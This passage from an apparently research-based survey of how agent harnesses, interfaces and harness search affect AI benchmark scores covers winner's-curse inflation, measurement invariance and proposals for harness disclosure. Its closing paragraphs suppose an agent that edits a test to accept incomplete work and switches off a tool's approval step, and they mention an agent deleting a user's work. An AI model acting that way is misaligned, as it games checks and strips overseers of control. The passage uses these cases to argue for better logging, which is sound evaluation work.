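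Kimi K3 did best with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Records of its attempts suggest that the file-editing tools explain the difference. Kimi often sent incomplete editing commands, and OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept leaving out the text to insert. Kimi avoided this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

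Time limits on commands had a similar effect. In one task, Kimi started an image-editing program in a way that made the program hang. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so Kimi received no response and the attempt ended after 40 minutes. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, checked the image the program had already produced and passed. GPT-6 Astra needed this protection less because it set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in Pi.

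These examples describe a mismatch between a model's habits and a harness's rules, but they don't show that the habits came from training with another harness. openJiuwen's advantage is also in some doubt, because Li, Zhou and colleagues assembled that agent themselves from a software framework. On two of the benchmarks, before each call to the model, they added a reminder of how much time was left. Kimi still led by 6.9 points on ALE-CLI, where the agent had no such reminder.

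The models' ranking changed with the harness in this study, as in *When Agents Fail*. However, *When Agents Fail* found that one harness, OpenCode, worked about equally well for all three of its main models. In *Harness-Bench*, choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of tasks with full credit by less than three percentage points compared with using the best single harness for all of them.

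Researchers need repeated runs to distinguish a lasting fit between a model and a harness from a lucky result. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a design that holds the tasks, model version, context window and time limit fixed, runs each combination of model and harness several times, and divides the variation in scores into the effects of the model, the harness, their interaction and chance differences between runs.

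## Methods for adapting the interface to the agent

A model can do well with one harness and badly with another, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability has to look for an interface that suits the agent. But this search can make the agent look better than it is, either because the new interface makes the task easier or because the evaluator mistakes a lucky result for a better interface.

### What an adapted interface may change

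Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that a fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides information that belongs to it. In the maze, an evaluator may draw the walls in a brighter colour, but marking the correct route would add information, and leaving out a wall would hide some.

One formal version of this rule requires a bijection between the states of the task and the presentations the agent receives, meaning that each state has its own presentation and each presentation stands for a single state. If two different mazes produced the same picture, the agent could not tell which one it was in. A picture and a text grid of the same maze satisfy the rule because a program can convert either into the other without losing information.

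A one-to-one mapping between mazes and presentations is not enough, because it does not account for how much computation the conversion takes. An interface could encrypt every maze with a secret key. Each maze would still have its own presentation, but the agent would have no practical way to recover the walls. An interface could also print the shortest route under each maze. The mapping would still be one-to-one, and the route would add no information because it can be calculated from the walls, but the agent would no longer have to find the route itself.

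Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the mapping needs further constraints but do not specify them. One could require the conversion to be much easier than the task. But a computer can find the shortest route through a small maze almost as easily as it can draw the maze, so the evaluator also has to decide which calculations belong to the ability being tested.

### Five ways to find a suitable interface

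| Method | What it needs | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert design with pre-tests | Knowledge of the agent, and time for trials | Apparatus, display and rewards | The designer wrongly assumes that the agent perceives and acts as people do |
| Parallel versions | One task with a version for each kind of agent | Display and controls | One version gives information that another lacks |
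| Developer's settings | Documentation or help from the developer | The harness | The settings suit other tasks, or favour the developer's product |
| Automated search | Many scored attempts and a program that proposes changes | Any part of the harness | The harness fits the tasks used in the search and no others |
| Further training | Access to the model's weights and a training signal | The model | The score describes a different agent |

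Further training adapts the agent to the interface instead of the reverse. It can produce large gains, as it did with batched clicks, but these gains show what a model can learn to do rather than what it could do before the training.

### Expert design: elephants, sticks and a cube

*Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011) describes a case in which a new apparatus revealed an ability. The researchers first gave bamboo sticks to three elephants at the Smithsonian National Zoological Park in Washington and put fruit out of reach beyond the bars of the indoor enclosure. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with the sticks, but never used them to reach for the fruit. Earlier studies had also found that elephants did poorly on such problems.

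The researchers then hung fruit from a cable outdoors and supplied sticks and an object to stand on. For three sessions they kept the fruit within reach so the elephants could get used to the setup. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, did not use the sticks here either. In his seventh test session, he rolled a large plastic cube under the fruit, stood on it with his front feet and pulled the fruit down. He did the same in later sessions, even when the researchers had put the cube out of sight. When they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he used the tyre in three of four sessions.

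Foerder and colleagues suggest that sticks are a poor tool for an elephant looking for food. To hold a stick, the elephant curls back the tip of its trunk, which it needs to smell and touch the food. The earlier experiments treated the trunk like a primate's hand.

Only one of the three elephants succeeded. The other two, both females, had been trained to push large objects and had a tub to stand on, but never moved it in 28 sessions. This apparatus may not have suited them either, so their failure is weak evidence of inability. Replacing a stick with a cube also changes what the animal has to do, so the cube is a new interface for the same task only if we define the task broadly, as getting food with the help of an object.

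Apes' test results can also depend on the interface. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* describes two studies in which apes moved food through a maze with traps. Among apes new to such tasks, those that could push the food with their fingers learned to avoid the traps, but only a few of those that had to use a stick did. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, chimpanzees in Leipzig failed to raise a floating peanut by adding water to its tube. With a new water dispenser, they did as well as a group elsewhere that had been more successful. They may have failed at first because they were too used to the old dispenser's ordinary purpose.

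Pre-tests help catch such problems. According to *Beyond the null*, researchers need experimental proof that an animal understood the task before they conclude that it lacks an ability, but not all studies with negative results provide this. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) add in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* that researchers have rarely checked whether tests for animals measure what they are supposed to.

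### Parallel versions: one arena for people and programs

Animal-AI is a virtual laboratory in which an agent moves around an arena, collecting rewarding objects and avoiding harmful ones. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a play mode for people and a training mode for programs. The arenas and simulated physics are the same in both.

| | Person in play mode | Program in training mode |
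|---|---|---|
| View | First-person, from behind or from above | First-person only |
| Image | 1,200 by 800 pixels, 60 frames per second | Square, 4 to 512 pixels wide, in colour or grey |
| Other information | Health bar, current reward and previous result | Current reward and, if the researcher chooses, health, speed, position and the objects along set lines of sight |
| Controls | Arrow keys, letter keys or a controller | One of nine actions per step, such as moving forwards or turning 6 degrees left |

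The two modes don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a reward rolls behind a wall and the researcher wants to test whether the agent remembers it is there. A person who can switch to the view from above will still see it, so the researcher has to lock the camera. A program that receives an image four pixels wide may never have seen the reward. The lines of sight cause a different problem, because they give the program the identity and distance of each object they hit, which a person has to judge by eye.

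*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compares children aged 6 to 10 with the best programs from a 2019 competition. The problems were new to both the children and the programs, which reduces the advantage of familiarity, although the children still had years of experience with real objects.

### Settings supplied by a developer

A developer knows how it trained its model and can point out a setting that an outside evaluator would miss, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. However, a developer's usual harness can be a poor choice for an unusual task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3% in Claude Code and 43.3% in a simplified version of VISTA, a harness designed for visual reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6% in Codex and 21.1%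 in the simplified VISTA. An evaluator using only the developers' harnesses would have underestimated Terra by at least 16 points and exaggerated Claude's lead.

A developer may also put more effort into adapting the interface to its own model than to competitors' models. To keep the comparison fair, an evaluator can invite every developer to recommend settings and also report results from a common harness.

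### Automated search over harnesses

In an automated search, one program improves the harness of another. This optimiser is usually a language model with programming tools. It reads the harness's code, its scores and the records of failed attempts, then proposes a change. The new harness runs on a set of tasks, and the optimiser uses the results to propose the next change. The weights of the model being tested stay the same.

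*HarnessFlow* (2026) arranges the search as a tree. Each node is a complete harness, and each branch is a change to the code, so the search can return to an earlier harness when a series of changes brings no improvement.

Running the candidates takes a lot of compute. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) points out that most methods run every candidate on the same full set of tasks, including tasks that all or none of them solve. It reduces this work by selecting the tasks that best distinguish the current candidates. A raw score on these tasks can guide the search, but it would be a poor estimate of ability because the selection leaves out many of the easiest and hardest tasks.

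The result also depends on the optimiser, the model that revises the harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had five leading models try to improve a harness within a fixed budget, with 111 scored runs across four kinds of task. Results differed more between optimiser models than between the coding harnesses those models worked in, and gains varied substantially from task to task. When a search finds no improvement, the cause may therefore be a weak optimiser rather than a harness that was already as good as possible.

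### The maximum over configurations

Whatever the method, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo define the agent's ability by its result with the best configuration:

U(π, M, Θ) is the maximum, over all θ in Θ, of the limit of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) as τ goes to infinity.

Here π is the agent, M is the collection of tasks, and Θ is the set of configurations. Υ is the score that an ordinary test gives the agent with configuration θ after testing time τ. The limit means that the evaluator tests each configuration long enough for the score to settle. In this formula, a configuration consists of time settings and resolution, but the same idea can apply to harnesses.

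If an agent solves 40% of mazes from pictures, 75% from text grids and 60% from written descriptions, U is 75%. The formula uses one configuration for the whole collection, so choosing a configuration for each task could give a higher score. Suppose an agent solves half of the mazes only from pictures and the other half only from text. Each configuration scores 50%, but an evaluator who chose the right one for every maze would report 100%.

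No evaluator can test every configuration indefinitely, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose a procedure that searches for a good one:

1. Start with an empty history of results.
2. Choose a task, a configuration and a time slot, taking the history into account.
3. Test the agent for that time and record the result.
4. Add the time slot, task, configuration and result to the history.
5. Return to step 2.

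Most of the difficulty is in step 2. After a poor result, the evaluator can try an easier task or a different configuration. After a good result, it makes sense to keep the configuration and try a harder task. If a program fails a ten-by-ten maze shown as a picture, the evaluator might try a three-by-three maze in the same format. If the program fails that too, showing the same small maze as a text grid tests whether the format was the problem. Changing the size and the format together would leave the cause of any improvement unclear.

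One proposed procedure starts with configurations that need little time, so that the evaluator can try many of them, and moves to longer time slots later. The procedure has no natural end, because an untried configuration might always be better. The anytime test is simpler because it does not adapt the resolution.

### Five levels of prior knowledge

The search becomes harder as the evaluator knows less. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish five levels:

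| Level | What the evaluator does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant | A person taking a familiar written test |
| 2 | The right timing and resolution | A program that reads images, but perhaps not small ones |
| 3 | Also the medium of communication | An animal that might respond to sounds, lights or smells |
| 4 | Also what the agent finds rewarding | An unfamiliar animal that ignores the food on offer |
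| 5 | Also which part of the surroundings is the agent | An insect colony that may act as a single agent |

At level 3, the evaluator can still use rewards to attract the agent's attention and find a medium that works. At level 4, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest inferring the agent's goals from its habits and from the changes it resists. At level 5, the evaluator first has to find something to test. People searching for extraterrestrial intelligence face this problem, and so could a moderator looking for intelligent programs among a social network's accounts.

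The authors acknowledge that evaluators can lack other combinations of knowledge. With a language model, for example, the evaluator knows which program to test and that it accepts text, but often has no good evidence that a promised reward matters to the model.

### Training the agent while testing it

An agent can learn during a long search for the right interface. If a rat fails in six versions of a maze and succeeds in the seventh, the seventh may suit it better, or it may have learned how mazes work from the first six. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that such a test mixes the ability an agent has with the ability it could acquire. They argue that, in principle, the right sequence of inputs could train any general-purpose computer to behave intelligently, so a long enough test could create the ability it was meant to measure.

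Animal researchers often have to use the same few animals in many experiments. According to *Performance of goats in a detour and a problem-solving test*, animals can learn what similar tests have in common, but it has been unclear whether testing also changes how they perform on later tests of a different kind. If a rat has already been tested in six mazes, a researcher can check whether that experience affects its performance in a seventh by comparing it with a rat that has never seen the first six.

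For some programs the solution is simpler, because the evaluator can reset them before each attempt. A language model with frozen weights starts afresh if the harness clears its history and notes. Resetting the model does not undo an automated search, though, because the search's results remain in the harness. If the optimiser has added a note that the left corridor of a particular maze is a dead end, every fresh copy of the agent starts with that knowledge. Such a note also breaks the fair-interface rule, so an evaluator should read the final harness as well as its score.

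### Why the best score can be both too low and too high

An incomplete search over interface configurations tends to underestimate an agent's ability, because it can miss the configuration that suits the agent best. The highest score it finds can still overestimate how well the winning configuration performs, because luck probably contributed to that score.

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent with ten harnesses, each independently on 100 tasks, and the agent's true accuracy is 50% with every harness. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed values averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.54 × 5, or about 58%, although no harness is better than any other.

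The expected best score rises with the number of harnesses and falls with the number of tasks:

| Harnesses, all with a true accuracy of 50% | 25 tasks each | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 54% |
| 16 | 68% | 59% | 54% |

Now suppose that an eleventh harness, which nobody tried, would raise the agent's accuracy to 65%. The reported 58% is 8 points too high for the harness that won and 7 points too low for what the agent could do:

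reported score − best possible = (reported score − winner's true accuracy) + (winner's true accuracy − best possible)

58 − 65 = (58 − 50) + (50 − 65) = 8 − 15 = −7.

The formula for U assumes unlimited testing of every configuration, so luck does not affect it. In a real search, trying more harnesses can bring the winner closer to the best possible, but it also raises the chance that luck inflates the reported score.

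Scoring the winner on held-out tasks, which weren't used in the search, corrects the inflation. The evaluator chooses the winner on the first 100 tasks and then scores it on 100 new ones. Its expected score on the new tasks is 50%, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. If the eleventh harness had been in the search and won, its expected score would be 65%. The new score still varies by chance, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. On average, it still underestimates how well the agent could do with the best interface, unless the search found that interface.

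The correction works only if the evaluator does not use the held-out results to continue the search, since the held-out tasks would then become search tasks. To measure a gain, the evaluator also has to score the original harness on the same held-out tasks.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the inflation in practice. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, producing four versions at a time and keeping the best if it beat the current one. With 16 tasks for choosing between versions, the final score on those tasks exceeded the accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, so the models had many chances to accept a harmful change that scored well by luck.

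Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including requiring the highest-scoring candidate to beat the current version again on other tasks. None of these rules gave reliably better final results than keeping the highest scorer. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the set of unused tasks also needs to be large.

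Their candidates were versions of one set of instructions, tested on the same tasks. Such versions tend to succeed and fail together, so luck inflates the best score less than in the example with ten independent tests. But reusing the same tasks each round lets the inflation build up.

### Harness search compared with simple retries

An automated search gives the agent many attempts at each task, and extra attempts alone can raise a score. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of using a budget of five attempts per task. They tested three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, starting from a harness with only a shell. The table shows averages over the models.

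| Method | Final answer correct, no automatic tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | Not applicable |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Search for one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Search for a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

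In the first column, the model had to judge its own work, and searching for a shared harness did slightly worse than a single attempt. In the second column, automatic tests showed whether each attempt had succeeded. Simple retries still did best, although a separate harness for each task came close.

With the tests available, the shared harness that the search selected solved 69.7% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original harness. Wang and colleagues contrast the 69.7% with 82.0% for five independent attempts. That comparison favours retries because it uses the tests to pick a successful attempt out of the five, which is impossible on a new task without tests. The second column of the table gives a fairer comparison.

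Wang and colleagues then separated the tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final score. The new harness averaged 63.2% on the 34 held-out tasks, the same as the original. They conclude that the search had mostly found shortcuts for particular tasks. However, they ran each model only twice on the held-out tasks, which is too little data to rule out a modest real gain, and ten tasks are a poor basis for choosing between harnesses.

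Searching helped much more on games. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it revised its attempts within the simplified VISTA, and 77.5% when it could also change its notes, tools and instructions. The same change raised Terra's score from 21.1% to 38.2%. When the models could change only their notes, Opus scored 59.3% and Terra 25.9%. The models' changes included tools that compared successive screens or kept track of routes. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gains were 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

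These gains differ in meaning from gains due to a better shared harness, because the model changed its harness while playing the game it was scored on. The experiment measured how well the model could adapt to that game, but not whether the new tools would help with another. Wang and colleagues suggest that games give more detailed feedback than Terminal-Bench and leave more room for improvement, since a shell is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks the models can solve.

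### Does harness search make more tasks solvable?

A better harness could help an agent succeed more often on tasks it can already solve occasionally, or it could enable it to solve new ones. The average success rate does not distinguish these effects. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, also measured pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

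pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in four attempts, pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

The ranking of two harnesses can depend on k, the number of attempts an agent gets at each task. Suppose there are two mazes. With one harness, the agent always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. With another harness, each attempt at either maze has a 30% chance of success, so the agent scores 30% with one attempt but 97% with ten.

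Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to search over up to 40 harnesses in each run and tested the chosen ones on separate tasks. LawBench tasks involve identifying the charges in a legal case, HotpotQA tasks require combining facts from several articles, and AppWorld tasks are chores in simulated applications. The researchers compared the chosen harnesses with the original harness and with a stronger system using the original harness. The stronger system was a larger model, except on AppWorld, where it was the same model at higher reasoning effort. The table shows the share of tasks each system solved at least once.

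| Tasks | Attempts per task | Original harness | Optimised harness | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 128 | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 128 | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

On LawBench, the optimised harness raised the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy by 25 points, and it beat the larger model by 16 points. With 64 attempts, however, the smaller model was 4 points behind. Most of its gain came from succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve. The gain held up on separate tasks, unlike the result of Wang and colleagues on Terminal-Bench. The two studies used different models, tasks and search budgets, so they don't show which of these caused the difference.

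With the optimised harness, the agent also failed four LawBench tasks that it had solved with the original, and solved seven that it had not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once in 64 attempts on average has more than a one-in-three chance of failing all of the next 64. Across both harnesses, the agent solved 60 of the 100 tasks, as many as the larger model, though with twice as many attempts. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can ever solve a task should therefore keep the results from several harnesses, not just the one with the best average.

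A harness can make a task solvable by getting the agent new information. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used the question as its second search query and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for Litto's name, found the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Kim and colleagues suggest that harness search helps more when the agent can gather information through its actions than when it only has to interpret a fixed text.

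The gains were smaller on hard questions. When the researchers repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions, single-attempt accuracy on such questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. In another version with looser limits on each attempt, the optimised harness was more accurate than the original on hard questions with one attempt but solved fewer of them within 128. The table's percentages for hard questions are consistent with a set of only 41. If so, the optimised harnesses solved two or three fewer questions than the larger model, so this shortfall is less certain than the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

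Kim and colleagues also tested the harness whose search had included LawBench on three new sets of texts. On all three, its success rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the original harness's. One reason, visible in its code, was that it chose its instructions according to the number and length of the possible labels. One set of instructions allowed several labels, which suits legal cases with more than one charge, but the harness also applied it to Banking77, a set of customer questions that each have only one correct label. When a customer who lived in the United States asked for a new card, the model added a second label to the correct one, so the scorer marked the answer wrong.

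## What can be concluded from scores obtained through different interfaces

If model A scores 60% in one harness and model B scores 50% in another, the gap could come from the models, the harnesses, or how well each model suits its harness. Whether the scores are sufficient evidence depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### Three claims

An evaluator needs a different test design depending on whether the goal is to compare models using the same interface, find out what a model can do with an interface that suits it, or measure how a product performs as people use it.

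| Claim | Design | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A does better than B with this harness | The same harness, tasks and limits for both models | Which model would do better with another harness |
| A can do these tasks | A search for a harness that suits A, scored on held-out tasks | That A is unable to do the tasks it failed |
| This product does these tasks well | The current product with its default settings, on tasks like those of its users | How much of the result is due to the model |

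For SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model in the same harness, Terminus-2, which has only a command line. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS considers this fairer than using each developer's own harness. Even a single evaluator's harness can change over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade come from different tests.

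CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, shows how a common harness can understate ability. Its maintainers first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in their own harness, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini then got much better results with a harness based on Claude Code, especially after a few grading errors were corrected. The maintainers checked his results and declared the benchmark solved. In an earlier comparison, CORE-Agent had been the more favourable harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with CORE-Agent and 6.7% with AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness.

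A developer's harness does not always help, though. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex seemed to outperform METR's default harnesses. Claude Code therefore appears to have helped Opus 4.5 on one set of tasks but not on another, so an evaluator has to look for a suitable harness for each kind of task.

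### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two models get these scores, in per cent, with two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |

Model A scores 10 points higher than model B with harness 1 but 15 points lower with harness 2. B has the higher average when both harnesses count equally. If harness 1 has weight w and harness 2 has weight 1 − w, the averages are 40 + 20w for A and 55 − 5w for B, so A leads whenever w is above 0.6. An evaluator who added a near copy of harness 1 with the same scores would get averages of 53.3 for A and 51.7 for B. The ranking would change even though the models had not, because the average depends on the choice of harnesses as well as the model.

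In this example, the three comparisons of models A and B give different results. Which model is better with a common harness depends on the harness, since A leads 60 to 50 with harness 1 and B leads 55 to 40 with harness 2. If nobody has tried any other harnesses, A has the better demonstrated performance, because its highest score is 60 and B's is 55. But if A's developer sells it with harness 2 and B's developer sells it with harness 1, B is the better product, scoring 50 to A's 40.

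Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. Switching from harness 1 to harness 2 lowers A's score by 20 points and raises B's by 5, so the effects differ by 25 points. An interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged. If A had scored 56 with harness 2, it would still have led B, but by 1 point instead of 10.

Establishing a reversal takes more data than establishing an interaction. If each score came from 100 independent tasks, the standard error would be about 7 points for each lead and about 10 for the interaction. The interaction would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, but A's lead with harness 1 would be only 1.4. The evaluator could be fairly confident that the harness affects the two models differently, but unsure that A is better with harness 1.

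### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing across groups or conditions. Write X for the score, θ for the agent's ability, and G for its group or the interface. Invariance requires that

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ).

In other words, once we know an agent's ability, knowing the interface should not change the score we expect.

Invariance can fail even when the ranking stays the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests models with common harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points with either harness. But someone who compared Claude's 34% with the general-purpose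 harness to GPT-5's 46% with SWE-agent would conclude that GPT-5 was better. Subtracting 34 points from the SWE-agent score would correct the comparison for these two models but not for o4-mini, which lost nearly 48.

Psychometricians analyse differential item functioning to find questions that break invariance. They match people from different groups by ability, usually estimated from the total score, and check whether one group gets a particular question wrong more often. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) suggests using this method to compare people with AI systems. If people and models with equal total scores on a maze test differed greatly on the mazes with one-way doors, the models might be misreading the symbol for a door.

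The method can miss a fault that affects every question. If a poor interface makes all the mazes harder for the models, their total scores fall and the evaluator matches the models with lower-scoring people, so no single maze stands out. To find such a fault, the evaluator has to test the same models with another interface.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues distinguish between random and systematic effects of a prompt. Paraphrasing a prompt may move scores up and down without changing the average, which makes the test less reliable. A prompt that consistently raises scores may bring in a second ability that the evaluator did not intend to measure. Averaging over many prompts reduces the random variation but does not remove a systematic effect.

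### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, support different claims. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

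The first argument justifies comparing models on that harness, but identical treatment does not mean the harness suits every model equally well. A model trained to rely on its earlier private reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes everything in its visible notes. The second argument works better for deciding whether a model is general than for ranking models. If generality includes coping with an unfamiliar interface, a failure counts against the model's generality whatever the cause. However, a single minimal harness is a very small sample of the interfaces a general agent might face.

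OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, and recommends that evaluators do the same. It says this was not the first time a generic harness had caused a surprisingly low score by dropping the models' reasoning. This is a good reason to think scores from the Standard harness understate what the models can do.

This is a weaker reason to use these settings for comparing models, which OpenAI also recommends. The settings are part of OpenAI's own service, so competitors would have to build equivalents for their models. Those could work differently, and the test would then compare whole systems rather than models alone. It would not measure OpenAI's products either, because Codex users also get tools that OpenAI left out of its ARC-AGI-3 harness. ARC Prize also can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so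 it can't check what the model carried forward.

ARC Prize now reports both a Standard score and a Provider Adapter score, and labels the harness used for each. Readers can use the Standard scores to compare models, and the difference between a model's two scores to see how much its developer's features help. They still can't compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score.

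Two harnesses also cover only some of the possible setups. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute its own code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Provider Adapter's results also reflect combined performance, because the adapter helps manage the model's memory.

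### Tracing 45.9% and 55.4%

In their May 2026 paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that comparisons between models on long tasks are not valid unless evaluators disclose the harness. One of their main examples is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with Scale AI's standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. They credit both figures to a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

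The first figure, 45.89% plus or minus 3.60 points, comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The source of the second, 55.4% for "Claude Code (Opus 4.5)", is less clear. A chart by the company Quesma (2026) labels it as self-reported, and Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* no longer listed it by November 2026. The comparison is therefore between an outside evaluator's result and a self-reported one with unknown settings. If both runs used the 731 public tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point difference, but the runs may have differed in more than the harness.

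Scale Labs did not test all models under the same conditions either. It ran the five highest-scoring models in mini-SWE-agent, and limited some other models to 50 turns instead of 250. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 6 points on this leaderboard, but the two models used different harnesses. Some newer Scale Labs leaderboards name the harness next to the model. For the second version of SWE-bench Pro, they list Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent at 99.2%. Readers can see that the harnesses differ, but can't tell how much they contributed to the scores.

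### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim that, for leading models of similar ability on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness added summaries and retries, and had fewer tools. The full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after an error.

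| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The researchers' formula attributes 3% of the variance in these averages to the model, 88% to the harness and 9% to the interaction between them. For models A and B above, the shares are 3%, 26% and 71%. The better harnesses in this experiment mostly helped all three models, so comparisons across harnesses are misleading, but the choice of harness has less effect on how the models rank within one.

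The paper also reports that the leading model changes with the harness in six of the nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of these six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. For example, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by half a point with the improved harness and trails it by 3 points with the other two. Repeated runs agreed to within one point, but a different sample of 100 tasks could easily reverse leads this small.

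The researchers made a large harness effect likely by choosing models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and designing very different harnesses. They acknowledge that their ratio of harness variance to model variance, 7.8, is not universal. They similarly contrast Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gap between harnesses on SWE-bench Pro with a 4.9-point range among six leading models, but scores on Scale's full leaderboard now range from 1.5% to 61.5%.

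In another reported example, MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped ranks after Morph's search tool, WarpGrep, was added. Morph says WarpGrep adds 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model it tested. Gains this similar could reverse a ranking only if the models were within about 0.1 points of each other, or if only one of them received the tool.

### Proposals for disclosing the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose attaching a "harness card" to every result that would describe the run's limits, tools, context handling, retry and stopping rules, logs, checks on the model's work, and permissions. To attribute a gain to the model or the harness, evaluators would also run at least two models in at least two harnesses, as in the example with A and B.

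Gertler and colleagues want a portable specification that describes any harness in the same terms. It has eight components:

- planning;
- context and memory;
- tools;
- standing instructions;
- sandboxing;
- permissions;
- checks and logs;
- the runtime, which handles matters such as retries and timeouts.

Sandboxing and permissions are treated separately because one can fail without the other. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, while permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking. If an agent deletes a user's work while the sandbox is intact, it has exposed a fault in the permissions.

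If the harness can change during a run, a description of the released product is not enough. Suppose an agent edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a tool permission to write files, and then switches off that tool's approval step. Each change may look minor, but together they weaken the checks and expand what the agent can do. The specification therefore records what the developer released, which parts may change, the starting configuration, every important change during the run, and the final configuration and outcome.

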